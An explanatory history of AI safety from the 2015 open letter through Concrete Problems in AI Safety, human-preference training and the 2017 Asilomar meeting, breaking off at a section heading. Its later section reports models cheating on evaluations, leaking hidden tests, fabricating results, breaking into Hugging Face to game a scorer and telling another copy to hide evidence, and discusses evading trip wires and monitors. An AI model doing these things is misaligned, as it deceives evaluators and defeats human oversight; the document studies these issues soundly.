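# The institutional history of AI safety, 2015–2025: from Concrete Problems to the International AI Safety Report

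## The field before 2016 and the open letter of January 2015

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. In 2014 the field had few full-time researchers and no dedicated government office. By the end of 2025, several states ran AI safety institutes, governments had held three summits that grew out of the field, and an international panel of scientists had published a report on AI safety. An open letter from January 2015 is a reasonable starting point because it was probably the first text on the subject that many leading AI researchers signed.

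### How a learning system gets its goal

Programmers write most software as explicit instructions. In machine learning, an engineer instead chooses a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it (the parameters), and an objective function, which is a quantity that scores the model's performance. For a program that recognises dogs in photographs, the objective might be the average error over a million labelled pictures. With parameters θ and N examples, each a picture x with its correct label y, training is a search for the θ that makes

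L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x; θ) lies from the right one. The usual method is to start from random parameters, compute which small change to each of them would lower L, make those changes, and repeat many thousands of times. Nobody writes down a rule for what a dog looks like, and usually nobody can read one off the parameters afterwards.

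Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to action. A program called the agent receives an observation, outputs an action and gets back a number, the reward. The situation changes and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for turning observations into actions) to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Around 2015 the London company DeepMind trained agents this way to play Atari video games, with the game's score as the reward.

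In both cases, training improves the score that the engineer defined. If that score does not accurately measure what the engineer wants, further training can raise it while making the behaviour worse.

Accidents, misuse and alignment are distinct concepts. The 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from how people designed or trained a machine-learning system. For example, a self-driving car might crash in snow because its makers trained it only on dry roads. Misuse is deliberately causing harm with an AI system, such as by using it to write malware. Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Poor alignment is one cause of accidents, but good alignment doesn't prevent misuse, because a system that does what its user intends will also do what a malicious user intends.

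### Warnings from outside, calm inside

Concern about giving machines badly chosen objectives predates modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and soon surpass human ability.

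For decades few people worked on AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and its small staff came to work mostly on mathematical logic and decision theory, with little contact with university computer science. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the case for concern about advanced AI to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). His central point was that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous and hard to correct.

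AI researchers had examined the matter themselves in 2008 and 2009 and were fairly unconcerned. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, commissioned a panel on long-term futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975 and where the organisers of the 2015 letter would hold a conference in 2017. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested that scientists should explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

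The panellists still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and they discussed how criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns. But they lacked the urgency of the biologists of 1975, who had met during a moratorium on experiments whose pace alarmed them. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists in 2009 openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

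### Puerto Rico

By January 2015 the mood had shifted. From 2 to 5 January, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston group that volunteers had set up the year before, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute's own record, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists the funders as the institute itself, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Horvitz and his co-chair from 2009, Bart Selman of Cornell, sat on the eleven-person scientific committee, along with all three founders of DeepMind.

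The sessions covered the economics of automation, the prospects for human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks in the session on the intelligence explosion. Its panel included both Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI from outside the field, and Shane Legg of DeepMind, which was building AI systems.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for that session, Selman recalled that the general feeling in the field in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no immediate action, and that warnings from outside it seemed alarmist. By 2015, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. He credited deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data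 than its inventors had in the 1980s. Many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime, and he noted that nobody had predicted the advance.

Selman also thought that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but that they did not agree on what to do about it. The biologists had been able to contain their experiments and ban some of them. Selman suggested that AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that the face recognition and autonomous navigation inside them had too many ordinary uses to restrict. He preferred safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within set bounds.

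It is hard to reconstruct how the participants got from there to a common text, because the organisers admitted no press and applied the Chatham House Rule, so nobody could publish another person's remarks without permission. Some of the slides are public, but there is no public record of the discussion.

### A letter that asked only for research

The Future of Life Institute released its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January 2015, the date of Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). It had over 70 signatories that day, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The number later passed 8,000. The letter is short and mild. Its signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and that its effect on society would probably grow. They recommended more research on making capable systems robust and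 beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter's strongest word for harm is "pitfalls", and it does not contain the words "risk" or "superintelligence".

The letter's mildness probably explains much of the breadth of its support. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures of deep learning, as well as Stephen Hawking, four MIRI researchers and eight of the 25 people on the 2009 panel. Signing did not commit anyone to do research, fund it or slow anything down, so people with very different estimates of the danger could all sign. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how worried the signatories were. The signatures do show that by January 2015 a senior AI researcher could publicly endorse safety research without embarrassment, which would have been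 less obvious in 2009.

### The research priorities

The letter came with a longer document of the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. A footnote in the version of 23 January lists Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark as its drafters (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Dewey was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute. Two colleagues supplied major input, and many others commented, including Horvitz, Selman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI.

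Part of the document covers economics, law and ethics. Its technical core divides safety research under four headings. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the later version published in *AI Magazine*, keeps the same four.

Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, which the drafters summed up as "Did I build the system right?" Their example was seL4, an operating system core that its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof is harder for a robot than for ordinary software, because φ has to describe a street or a hospital ward that the designer knows only in part, instead of a known machine. It is harder still if the system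 learns.

Validity concerns the question "Did I build the right system?" Even when the proof is correct, φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be the wrong requirement. In an example Russell and colleagues took from the textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It best meets this requirement by endlessly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Researchers now use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. No theorem can rule it out in general, because "beneficial" has no formal definition against which to check ψ.

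Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating a system. The drafters pointed to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, and to a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA that aimed to prevent many such bugs by designing hardware and software together.

Control is the last resort, and concerns the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The example was the moment when an automated car returns control to a human driver. Engineers have to design that handover so that the driver can take over.

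Russell and colleagues went through these four headings twice, once for the near term and once for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Under the heading of control, the near-term problem was how people could keep control of a self-driving car, and the long-term problem was how they could keep the ability to switch a system off. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task will tend to select actions that prevent its shutdown, since it can't complete the task once it is off. They called systems without this tendency "corrigible", a term MIRI researchers had coined with a colleague. Covering both periods was clever politics as well as good organisation, because an engineer who cared only about self-driving cars and a philosopher who worried about superintelligence could each find their own problem on the same list. Despite the word "priorities" in its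 title, the document gives examples of research without ranking them and leaves the choice among them to others.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, thought the long-term half of this was premature, though he did expect AI to take people's jobs. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported the best-known form of his objection: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng had sat on the 2009 panel. In an earlier interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path to such dangers from the systems he and others were then building.

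Russell answered him in *Human Compatible* (2019). He pointed out that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already investing heavily in making AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison was a project to settle Mars whose planners had not considered air, water or food.

Russell and colleagues had already made a more general case in the priorities document, though not in reply to Ng. It argued that experts' confidence that something is far off is weak evidence. Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The document also argued that the probability need not be high to justify a modest research budget, just as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. This argument is sound, but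 it answers only half of Ng's objection. His comparison implies both that the problem is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet, and early research is worth funding only if it will be useful later. Whether research done in 2015 would apply to the systems of 2030 depended on whether those systems would resemble the ones people could already study. One method on the document's list was relevant to this question and came partly from Ng himself. He and Russell had published together in 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by observing what they do.

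Criticism led the authors to add a passage to the *AI Magazine* version that was not in the January one. In it, they complain that people had called their agenda "anti-AI" and reject the label.

### The first grants

On 15 January, four days after the letter, CSER (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a grant programme that the Future of Life Institute would run. In the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk said that the researchers' signatures had persuaded him: "I agree with them". He had spoken in Puerto Rico and was already an adviser to CSER, so the letter can hardly have introduced him to the subject.

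The first round was limited to $6 million of Musk's gift, spread equally over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, followed the applications closely, judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) named 37 winning teams from almost 300 applicants and put their planned funding at about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million to 37 researchers.

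The projects, like the document behind them, covered a wide range of topics. Three teams worked on systems that learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep a superintelligent system's goals in line with human interests, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon studied how AI systems could explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, proposed algorithms that would detect situations their designers had not foreseen and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Other grants funded work on the economics of automation and on human control over weapons. The institute recommended the largest grant, $1.5 million, for a policy research centre that Bostrom would lead.

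Deep learning, the technique that had changed Selman's mind, was somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because the grants were small. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Dario Amodei, who helped Open Philanthropy review the applications, would soon write a safety agenda for deep learning systems, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems*, with colleagues including two of the grant recipients, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt.

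Two organisations that became important later were also founded in this period. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk as co-chair and Ilya Sutskever, another Puerto Rico participant, as research director. In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The overlap in people does not show that the conference led to the founding of either organisation.

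The same four questions apply to the letter and to the later documents in this history: who wrote the text, how the people behind it reached agreement, whom it bound, if anyone, and what it led to that would not have happened anyway. The grants are the letter's clearest such effect, though Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere.

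## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), funded in part by a Future of Life Institute grant, set out five problems that researchers could immediately begin to study through experiments on existing learning systems. It covered only accidents in machine learning, whereas the 2015 priorities document had ranged from labour economics to mathematical proof.

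Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. The grant was Christiano's. Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Dewey, who had all played a part in the events of 2015, commented on the paper. Karnofsky (2016) recommended it on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in a note also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and disclosed that four of the six authors were the organization's friends and technical advisors. According to Open Philanthropy, Amodei and Steinhardt had gone with Holden Karnofsky to discuss strategy with MIRI in 2013. So at least some of the authors knew the older, more philosophical work on AI safety when they decided to write something different.

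### Leaving superintelligence out

Google announced the paper on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, in which Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper's argument was narrower. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without invoking a superintelligent system with a badly chosen objective, though they did not deny that such a system would be dangerous. They also thought that debates about such scenarios tended to lack precision, as some critics had complained.

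Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, published a conversation from that summer between Amodei, who had since moved to OpenAI, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Amodei had come to the subject through ordinary failures. While working at Baidu and Google, he had noticed that a speech recogniser could be almost as good as a person on clean recordings of unaccented Americans but terrible on accented or noisy speech. A Google photo application had labelled people of colour as gorillas, which he blamed partly on its training data. He had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking and called his difference with them tactical. Researchers studying a fault in an existing system can guess at an explanation, test it and try again. He thought science got most of its results this way, and that the method could not be used on a machine that did not exist.

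This was a reply to the remaining half of Ng's objection, that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet. But it largely excluded dangers that appear only in systems far more capable than those of 2016. The priorities document had made control, including the ability to switch a system off, one of its four headings. *Concrete Problems* mentioned the off switch only in parentheses, as "an interesting problem in its own right".

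Amodei, who co-wrote the paper and so was not a neutral judge of its reception, told Baum that AI researchers had received it very well. Even Oren Etzioni, a vocal sceptic about long-term risk, had said in the press that "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei said that people who worried about superintelligence liked the paper too, because they could see side effects and reward hacking as milder forms of their own concerns.

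### Three sources of failure and five problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The paper classifies the harm the robot might do by where the robot's design went wrong.

If the designer writes the wrong objective function, the robot will behave badly even if it learns perfectly from unlimited data. The wrong objective can cause negative side effects, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its way. It can also lead to reward hacking. A robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no mess can switch off the camera or cover the mess with something opaque.

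The designer may instead have a correct way of judging the robot's work that is impractical to use often. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put a stray phone aside. It could get every case right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but people would not accept so many interruptions. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour out of a small amount of checking.

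Learning can go wrong even when the objective is correct. The problem of safe exploration arises because a robot that learns by trial and error has to try new things, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. The last of the five problems is distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learns from and the data it encounters in use. A robot trained on factory floors may use chemicals too harsh for an office, or wash the office pets with soap.

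Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly reviewed. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong on a power grid. The paper therefore called for agents that could predict danger from slight knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. The paper also proposed a suite of toy environments containing many different traps, and DeepMind researchers built something similar, AI Safety Gridworlds, in 2017.

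Failures caused by wrong objectives had received much less study. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that earlier agents and their environments had been too simple for such failures to matter. It predicted that this would change as engineers used reinforcement learning more, put agents into more complicated environments and let them act without a person approving each step.

### Penalising side effects

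A designer who worries about the vase can subtract reward for breaking it. But an office holds countless other things that a robot could damage, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on change. Let s₀ be the state of the world when the robot starts, sᵢ its state at step i, and d a measure of the distance between two states. The simplest idea is to replace the task reward R(sᵢ) with

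R(sᵢ) − λ · d(sᵢ, s₀)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A broken vase now costs the robot something, because it makes sᵢ differ from s₀. The trouble is that every other difference costs it something too, whoever or whatever caused it. If someone moves a chair, or a plant on the windowsill grows, the distance goes up and the reward goes down. Training would favour a robot that puts the chair back and trims the plant. An agent with this penalty resists natural change and other people's actions as well as avoiding its own side effects.

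A more sensible approach is to compare the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The penalty becomes λ · d(sᵢ, sᵢ′), where sᵢ′ is the state that a passive policy, such as standing still, would have led to by step i. The robot is no longer penalized for changes to the chair and the plant, which would have happened anyway, but it is still penalized for the change to the vase. However, it is hard to say what counts as passive, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The designer could instead use a safe but inefficient policy as the baseline and let the robot improve on it, but someone would then have to supply a policy known to be safe.

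Both penalties also depend on how the designer describes a state. A spinning fan stays in the same state if the description includes only that the fan is on, but changes state constantly if the description includes the position of the blades.

Another proposal was to penalise the capacity to cause change. We might prefer that the robot never carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. Information theory has a candidate measure called empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions A and the future state S:

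E = max I(A; S)

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting state, taken over all the ways of choosing the actions. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that someone could learn about the actions by looking at the resulting state. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and giving it the key increases its empowerment. Researchers usually reward agents for increasing empowerment, but a safety penalty would discourage them from doing so.

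Amodei and colleagues then showed why simply penalizing empowerment would not work. Suppose an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses. It has two possible actions, so its choice carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information, and I(A; S) cannot exceed 1 bit, the same limit as for a desk lamp's switch. The measure can also overstate impact. If someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, its actions can be fully recovered from the notes, so its empowerment is at the maximum even if it has no other effect on the world. The penalty can even encourage damage, because smashing a vase now leaves the agent with one fewer option later.

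"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still presented empowerment as somewhat encouraging, because it showed that a simple formula can capture something as general as influence. The paper suggested starting with an agent that has to move a block past vases, with the vases randomly rearranged in every episode and not mentioned in the agent's reward. It also said that no penalty of this kind would replace extensive testing.

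### A reward in one episode out of ten

An office manager wants, roughly, for the robot's work to earn a high mark from someone who spends hours inspecting it. Nobody can inspect every training example that closely, so designers use signals that are easier to measure, such as the amount of visible dirt, even though these match the manager's aim imperfectly.

Amodei and colleagues turned this into a problem they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent receives its reward in only a fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task), but the researchers judge it on all of them. They proposed giving the reward in a random 10% of episodes and testing whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would with a reward in every episode, but they had not run this test. They recommended starting with easy control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where they thought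 success quite likely, and then moving on to Atari games.

The test is demanding. An agent that ignores the episodes without a reward needs about 10,000 attempts to collect 1,000 rewards, and to do better it must learn something from the other 9,000. One way is to train a second model on the 1,000 scored attempts to predict the reward from what happened, then use its predictions to score the rest. The system might discover that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to the result of a full inspection, and later that visible dirt is an easily observed guide to the answer. If the full inspection, which finally counts, includes looking under the rug, sweeping a mess there would not help, because the lack of visible dirt would no longer match the inspection's result.

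"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed letting the agent choose when to request the reward. In the game Space Invaders, the agent might do so for the few frames in which an enemy ship blows up and work out most of the scoring from those.

### Distributional shift in numbers

Suppose a robot's vision system misidentifies 2% of the objects it sees in offices and 20% of those it sees in factories, and that 90% of its training pictures come from offices. (The numbers are invented.) On data like its training data, its average error is

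0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Now a customer uses it mainly in factories, with only 10% of the objects in offices:

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

The error is almost five times as high, although the system is unchanged. Amodei and colleagues were particularly worried that a learning system in this situation is often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so nobody gets a warning.

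Importance weighting is a way of predicting the second figure from the original pictures. Let p₀(x) be the probability of meeting an input x in training and p*(x) the probability of meeting it in use. Each training example gets the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), which is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, for an office picture and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a factory picture. The weighted average error on the training data is then

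0.9 × 0.11 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 20% = 18.2%

which is correct. It works because p₀(x) × p*(x)/p₀(x) is just p*(x). An engineer can use the same weights to retrain the system for its new surroundings.

The method relies heavily on the rarest examples, though. Out of 1,000 training pictures, about 100 come from factories, and those 100 carry 90% of the weight. The estimate of 18.2% therefore has a standard error (the typical size of its random deviation) of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 for an estimate from 1,000 labelled pictures taken in the new surroundings. If only one training picture in a thousand came from a factory, its weight would be 900 and the standard error about 40 points, which would make the estimate worthless. If no pictures came from factories, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Amodei and colleagues note that, in general, the variance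 of the estimate is very large, or even infinite, unless p₀ and p* are close together. The method therefore works best when the new surroundings resemble the training data, which is when the engineer needs it least.

The calculation also assumes that the same input has the same correct answer in both places, or p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), which statisticians call covariate shift. This assumption can fail, since a half-empty bottle might be rubbish in an office but a solvent somebody needs in a factory. Checking it takes labelled data from the place of use, and engineers seldom have much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for systems that could estimate their own error on unlabelled data and respond to unfamiliar inputs by acting cautiously or asking a person.

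### Learning from human preferences

The direct sequel, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), dealt with oversight. Christiano and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, wrote it with Tom Brown and three DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg. They trained agents without showing them a reward function. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie or declined to compare them.

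From these choices a neural network, the reward predictor, learned to assign a number to each moment of behaviour. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals that it assigns to the two clips, the model of the human judge is

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two totals are equal, the chance is one half. If R₁ is greater by 1, it is about 73%. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Training adjusts the predictor to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to increase the predicted reward, and the agent's new behaviour provides new clips for people to compare. The researchers mostly showed people pairs on which several versions of the predictor disagreed, although on some tasks this worked less well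 than choosing pairs at random.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because a clip of a second or two from that game is hard to judge. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. A backflip is easy to recognise, but it's not clear how anyone would write a reward function for one.

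People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This is well below the 10% in the 2016 test, although comparing clips is a different task from scoring whole episodes. For an Atari game, the labour would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

The experiments also produced a good example of reward hacking. *Concrete Problems* had suggested training a reward function in advance and then freezing it so that an agent could not influence it, but warned that this could create other weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues tried a version in which the predictor learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, using a program that knew the true score in place of the human judge. On Pong, the table tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score any, because the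 predictor had captured only part of what the game rewards. The same rally then repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

OpenAI later used the same method to train chatbots. Amodei and Christiano were co-authors on a 2020 OpenAI paper in which people compared written summaries instead of video clips. OpenAI next had people compare answers to instructions, trained a reward predictor on their choices and used it to train language models. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, grew out of that work. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites the research on games, summaries and instruction-following models as one literature.

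Christiano and colleagues said that they were following the basic approach of papers from 2012 and 2014, and claimed scaling it up to deep learning as their own contribution. Somebody would probably have done that eventually, so the 2016 agenda's influence shows more in who did it and how soon. Amodei and colleagues had also remarked in 2016 that a good solution would be useful apart from safety. They were right, as the technique that made language models better behaved also made them much easier to sell. But it needs a judge who can recognise good work, so the problem of scalable oversight returns when an answer is too long or too technical for the judge to assess.

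### Failures in deployed systems

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe of the AI Now Institute doubted that the 2016 categories describe how AI systems fail in practice. Their paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight with real cases.

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads are exploring in the technical sense, and other people bear the risk. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators found that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour but "rarely did so", and blamed an inadequate safety culture. Similarly, the driver in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 could have overridden Autopilot at any moment,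 but he had come to rely on it and was not ready to act.

Raji and Dobbe illustrated side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed customers' private viewing records and led to a class action lawsuit. The harm came from a company decision, before any algorithm had acted. Their example for oversight was a cancer-treatment adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston built on IBM's Watson system for $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system was trained on guidelines and journal articles. It could not adapt when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment based on evidence from very few patients, and no physician ever trusted it enough to use it on real patients.

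Raji and Dobbe concluded that the 2016 taxonomy focuses on what a developer controls, such as the reward and training, and assumes the developer has good intentions. They wanted safety research to start from case studies, examine mistakes in everyday engineering, and give the people affected a say in what counts as safe.

Some of this criticism can be answered. Amodei and colleagues restricted themselves to accidents and listed privacy, fairness and misuse as separate, urgent subjects, so it is a little unfair to hold the Netflix lawsuit against their account of side effects. Raji and Dobbe also left out distributional shift, which fits the Watson case rather well, because medicine had changed since the material the system learned from was produced. Uber's software did fail, and a car that recognised pedestrians wherever they crossed might have prevented that death, whatever the managers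 were doing. Raji and Dobbe picked their four cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often the organisation is the main cause.

The central point still holds, I think comfortably for a short workshop paper. None of the five problems accounts for the manager who never looks at the recordings.

A method for safe exploration helps only if someone uses it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 agenda, covered the institutions around AI systems under a separate heading, but the dispute continued. Dobbe (2025) made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

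### Reward hacking ten years later

Raji and Dobbe did not discuss reward hacking either, and by 2026 it was interfering with the measurement of AI systems. Amodei and colleagues had traced it to several causes. Sensors show only part of the world, complicated programs contain bugs, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions may tamper with whatever computes its reward. A measure can also stop working once it becomes a target. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may normally be a fair sign of how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues thought that the simple systems of 2016 might avoid these problems or that engineers could correct them easily, but they expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

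METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into it that June while testing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the length of task it completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

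METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

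The finding warrants caution because, as METR noted, the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and because OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. But OpenAI had little reason to want the finding exaggerated, and R&D World quotes the company's own system card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

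In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had been trying to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheated answers. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

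*Concrete Problems* had suggested catching this sort of behaviour with trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that engineers monitor and that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. It also warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and do harm less visibly. METR had a similar worry about Sol's successors. It took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, which suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. But OpenAI had told METR of incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If a later model appears to cheat much less, it may have improved or learned to evade the monitoring, and METR thought that no outside evaluator could tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

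## The Asilomar principles, 2017

*Concrete Problems* listed work for researchers to do. Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, tried to get researchers and companies to agree on rules of conduct. It brought more than a hundred people to Asilomar in California from 5 to 8 January 2017, and they approved 23 principles for developing AI.

Many of the people who would run the industry over the next decade attended. The attendance list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Larry Page of Google and Elon Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, also came, as did Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute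 later that year. The organisers posted talks and slides whenever the speaker agreed, so the public record is much fuller than for Puerto Rico.

The choice of Asilomar recalled the 1975 meeting there, where biologists assigned each class of recombinant DNA experiment a level of containment and put off the most dangerous ones. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to get its funding. Nobody at the 2017 meeting had similar control over AI research, because companies were paying for much of the most expensive work themselves.

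### The 90% rule

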